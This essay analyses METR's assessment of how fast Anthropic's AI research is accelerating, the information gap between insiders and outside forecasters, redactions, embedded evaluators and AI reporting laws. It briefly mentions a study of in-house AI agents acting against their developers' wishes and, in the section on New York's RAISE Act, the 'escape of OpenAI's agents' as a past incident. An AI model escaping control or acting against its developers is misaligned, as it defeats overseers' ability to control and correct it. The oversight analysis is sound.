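Before the assessment, METR's staff thought a marked acceleration would be surprising. They reasoned that more research effort tends to bring diminishing returns and that progress had depended heavily on growing compute, so an acceleration would probably require a notable increase in some other input (uncutnews.ch, *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's text). Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Zvi.

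Those expectations were lower than METR's final central estimate, and Greenblatt's range was much narrower than METR's final range. For these forecasters, the new evidence mainly moved the median. Over six months, the difference between a pace of 1.2 and a pace of 2 is about six index points, slightly more than the distance to the threshold in the earlier example.

Some outsiders had come closer using public figures. In June, Anthropic reported that its engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, though its *When AI builds itself* cautioned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. In July, METR researcher Kwa (2026) argued that if the code was as good and as concise as before, standard economic models implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output. Some of his colleagues disagreed.

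A simple model shows how an eightfold rise in code could double research. Suppose that research output depends on code and on everything else, with coding having a weight of $s$. If everything else stays the same, eight times as much code multiplies output by

$$8^{s}.$$

This equals 2 if $s$ is one third and 2.8 if $s$ is one half. The result depends heavily on the weight $s$, which no outsider knows, and on the assumption that the new code is as useful as the old.

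Doubling researchers' productivity need not double the pace at which models improve, because researchers still have to wait for chips to run experiments, and many ideas fail. In October, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, this was about double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The October figure came from emoji votes in informal Slack polls, and METR treated it as very loose evidence.

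Redwood Research had already questioned such claims in April, after Anthropic reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Its *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* said that, taken literally, this would be as if every technical employee worked four hours for each actual hour, in meetings as well as in coding, and judged that very unlikely. METR's later findings don't contradict that judgment, since a company could double its pace with a much smaller gain per person or fail to double it with a larger one.

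### Whether the public evidence was enough

Zvi made only minor changes to his forecasts after reading METR's findings, and thinks anyone who made major ones had been wrong beforehand. People with inside information had been warning for months that progress was fast. He was surprised that METR was surprised. He also points out that Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR published.

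Zvi concedes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Mythos was a one-off step and that the rate of progress had not changed. He had always been sceptical of that argument but calls it "a valid claim", and says the scores of the unreleased models rule it out. So the public evidence was enough for forecasters who already trusted the companies' warnings, but those who gave the warnings less weight, perhaps because Anthropic was about to sell shares, had no good way to tell whether the rate had changed.

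Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold, based on her reading of METR's findings and the company's policy. Todd, whom Zvi quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's figures on its internal research and expected Claude to be leading that research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. His forecasts rest on a short, steep curve, and METR's range allows for much slower progress.

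METR's estimate is evidence about Anthropic only. An outsider who now doubles the slope for OpenAI or Google assumes that those companies gain as much from their own models as Anthropic does. The 1.4 estimate, which includes every developer's models, is a reason to be cautious about that assumption.

### Two and a half months of foresight

Buck and Anders of Redwood Research, who put an insider's advantage at two and a half months, warned that it could grow if one company pulled far ahead. Faster progress would also put outsiders further behind, even if the delay and the level of secrecy stayed the same. An outside forecaster whose information was two and a half months old would have been 3.3 points behind on Anthropic's index at the company's earlier rate, and could be 6.2 points behind at 1.9 times that rate.

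The unreleased models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, allow a rough check on how long the delay is. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. METR published on 5 November, so the public waited between a few weeks and about four months for evidence about models that staff could already study. That is consistent with Redwood's guess. But the public learned about these models only because Anthropic had invited METR in, and the public still can't use them.

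One of the most useful dates METR obtained was the day each model became available to most Anthropic employees. Outsiders normally date a model by its release, which leaves unreleased models off the timeline and makes progress look slower when a release is delayed. With the internal date, a forecaster can place every model on the same timeline.

If an assessment takes a long time, much of the developer's advantage can also be gone before outsiders learn the results. METR's staff began work twelve weeks before the public read their conclusions. Some of the data were much more recent, but a warning about a model that existed in August would have reached most regulators in November.

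### The dispute over redaction

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying they protected commercially sensitive details and avoided giving other companies a roadmap. He argued that faster rivals would worsen the risks METR was worried about. In the statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, he called the decision a trade-off and said he thought Anthropic had judged it correctly, though the company was still weighing it.

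METR accepted the terms but did not endorse the reasoning. It wrote that the public would have to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal, given how important the questions were. It also disclosed that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Readers therefore have to trust an evaluator that needs the company's goodwill to continue its work. METR did say publicly that Anthropic had understated the acceleration, which is some evidence that this dependence did not stop it from criticising the company.

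Zvi would have liked fewer redactions but preferred a redacted report to none. He also supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version. Brinsa objects to the timing, arguing that if a model helps to build its successor, oversight has to happen after an internal advance but before the developer discloses it.

The roadmap argument is strongest for methods, because a description of a new training technique could save a competitor months of work. It is weaker for forecasts of a future model's scores, from which a regulator would learn roughly what to expect but not how to achieve it. A forecast can still help competitors by showing that a large gain is possible, but that is mainly a reason to give it to a regulator in confidence, which Anthropic's argument doesn't rule out.

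Anthropic hasn't always removed so much. METR stated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what it explicitly noted. That study examined the danger that AI agents inside the companies would act against their developers' wishes. The later assessment examined what makes models improve quickly, which is far more valuable to a competitor, so the evidence forecasters most need will probably be the most heavily redacted.

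McCandlish promised that Anthropic would share its analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets its thresholds. The company does not appear to have published the analysis by late November. The quiet period after its share sale may be part of the reason. The analysis would let outsiders compare Anthropic's central estimate with METR's, but they would still need the redacted evidence to check either estimate.

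### Asking the developer questions

An evaluator can learn something useful by asking a developer about its records, even without seeing them. In August 2025, METR sent OpenAI a list of assurance questions about how it had trained GPT-5 and whether anything in the training could make METR's test results misleading. METR received the answers before the model's release, and the public got a summary. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve what METR published.

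An outsider can learn a lot from one honest yes-or-no answer. Suppose an evaluator asks the company in the earlier worked example whether its own forecast is above the public one. If the difference between the two forecasts is normally distributed, learning its sign alone removes $2/\pi$, or 64%, of its variance. The full records would remove 41 of the outsider's 50 units of variance, so the answer would remove about 26 and narrow the error bar from 7.1 points to 4.9. Learning the final loss would narrow it only to 5.8, because the loss is just one of the records that the company's forecast combines.

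An evaluator who sees no records cannot check the company's answer until the model is released, and a company that wants to avoid scrutiny has a reason to understate its forecast. Outsiders could later compare the answer with the finished model, but any one forecast can be wrong for innocent reasons. The method would work best if companies answered the same question for every model, because outsiders could eventually detect a habit of underestimating.

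METR has moved from asking about single models towards assessing whole companies. In its November 2025 progress report, it planned regular assessments based on capability tests, real-world effects, extrapolation and information requested from each developer (METR, 2025). Its work at Anthropic went further because METR could compare what staff told it with the company's own data.

### Embedded evaluators

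In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and internal system access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish its assessments without prior approval. McCandlish said this arrangement was separate from the acceleration assessment, which began earlier in the year under different terms.

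Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the acceleration assessment. Under the new terms for the embedded team, it can ask for redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks each redaction was justified. If those limits hold, future readers may see much more of the evidence about training compute and test results. Outsiders also lack records of architecture, but these matter less for forecasting a single model than the loss or the test scores.

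Anthropic gives outside evaluators three levels of access, and METR is so far the only evaluator at the highest. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* explains that evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. A forecaster worried about biological weapons may therefore depend on results that Anthropic can prevent from being published. Evaluators at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval.

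Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners that bank regulators keep inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks the comparison counts against Anthropic, because banks have whole teams of rotating examiners and decades of established procedure. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said, predicting that they would spend most of their time keeping up with documents. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security welcomed the news and hoped other developers would copy it.

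Krell is right about an audit of everything the company does, but a forecaster needs less. The assessment from August to October took the equivalent of two and a half people, and a team of six with a standing list of perhaps a dozen numbers could update a forecast every week. An embedded team can also see a result on the day a test finishes, which none of the other arrangements allows. But unlike bank examiners, who work for a regulator with legal powers, METR is there at Anthropic's invitation. OpenAI has promised a similar scheme.

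### Published losses and reporting laws

Outsiders can also learn from figures that a company publishes itself. From OpenAI's loss figures, everyone can learn at the same time how far pretraining has progressed, but OpenAI chose when to publish them. Outsiders cannot confirm the figures without both the base models and the private code on which OpenAI measured the loss. An embedded evaluator could confirm them in an afternoon, so publication and embedded evaluation would work better together.

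Laws don't depend on a company's goodwill. The EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has used, or will use, more than $10^{25}$ FLOP in training. The notice can arrive unusually early, before training ends. But the runs that forecasters care about use far more compute than that, so the notice alone reveals little that they didn't already assume.

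The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is more useful. Companies that sign it send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models by the time the model goes on the market. The report outlines the model's architecture, training methods and data. Companies also have to estimate when they will build a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of their models has reached, and justify the estimate. That is close to the forecast a regulator wants, and it comes from people who have the records. The AI Office can request documents and test models itself, but the public sees at most a summary.

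California's SB 53 covers the risk from models that a company uses only internally, which the EU reports largely miss. The quarterly reports to the state could have alerted officials to a model like Model 2 while it was still unreleased. But the reports have no required minimum content and only a single advisor to read them, so they may contain nothing a forecaster could use. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report problems, so a dishonest report could be exposed later.

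New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. An incident can reveal an ability that nobody had tested for, as the escape of OpenAI's agents did, but only after the model has it.

| Method | Missing information it supplies | Who gets it | When | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance questions | Answers about training or the company's forecast | Evaluator | Before release | Nobody directly, until release |
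| METR's assessment | Compute, efficiency, internal scores, forecasts | METR; the public gets the conclusions | After about twelve weeks | METR, in part |
| Embedded evaluators | Potentially most records | METR; the public gets its assessments | As the records are made | METR |
| Published losses | Final pretraining loss | Everyone | When the company chooses | Nobody outside without access |
| EU rules | Minimum compute; outline of data and design; the company's own timeline | AI Office | Compute sometimes before training ends, most of the rest at release | AI Office |
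| SB 53 | Risks from internal use | California officials | Usually every three months | Officials, with little to go on |
| RAISE Act | Safety incidents | New York officials | Within 72 hours, from 2027 | Officials, after the event |

None of these laws requires a developer to hand over its loss curve or the scores of unfinished checkpoints during training. For now, an outsider can see those only if the company agrees. A rival government receives none of the confidential reports, so it has only METR's public conclusions and whatever figures the companies publish.
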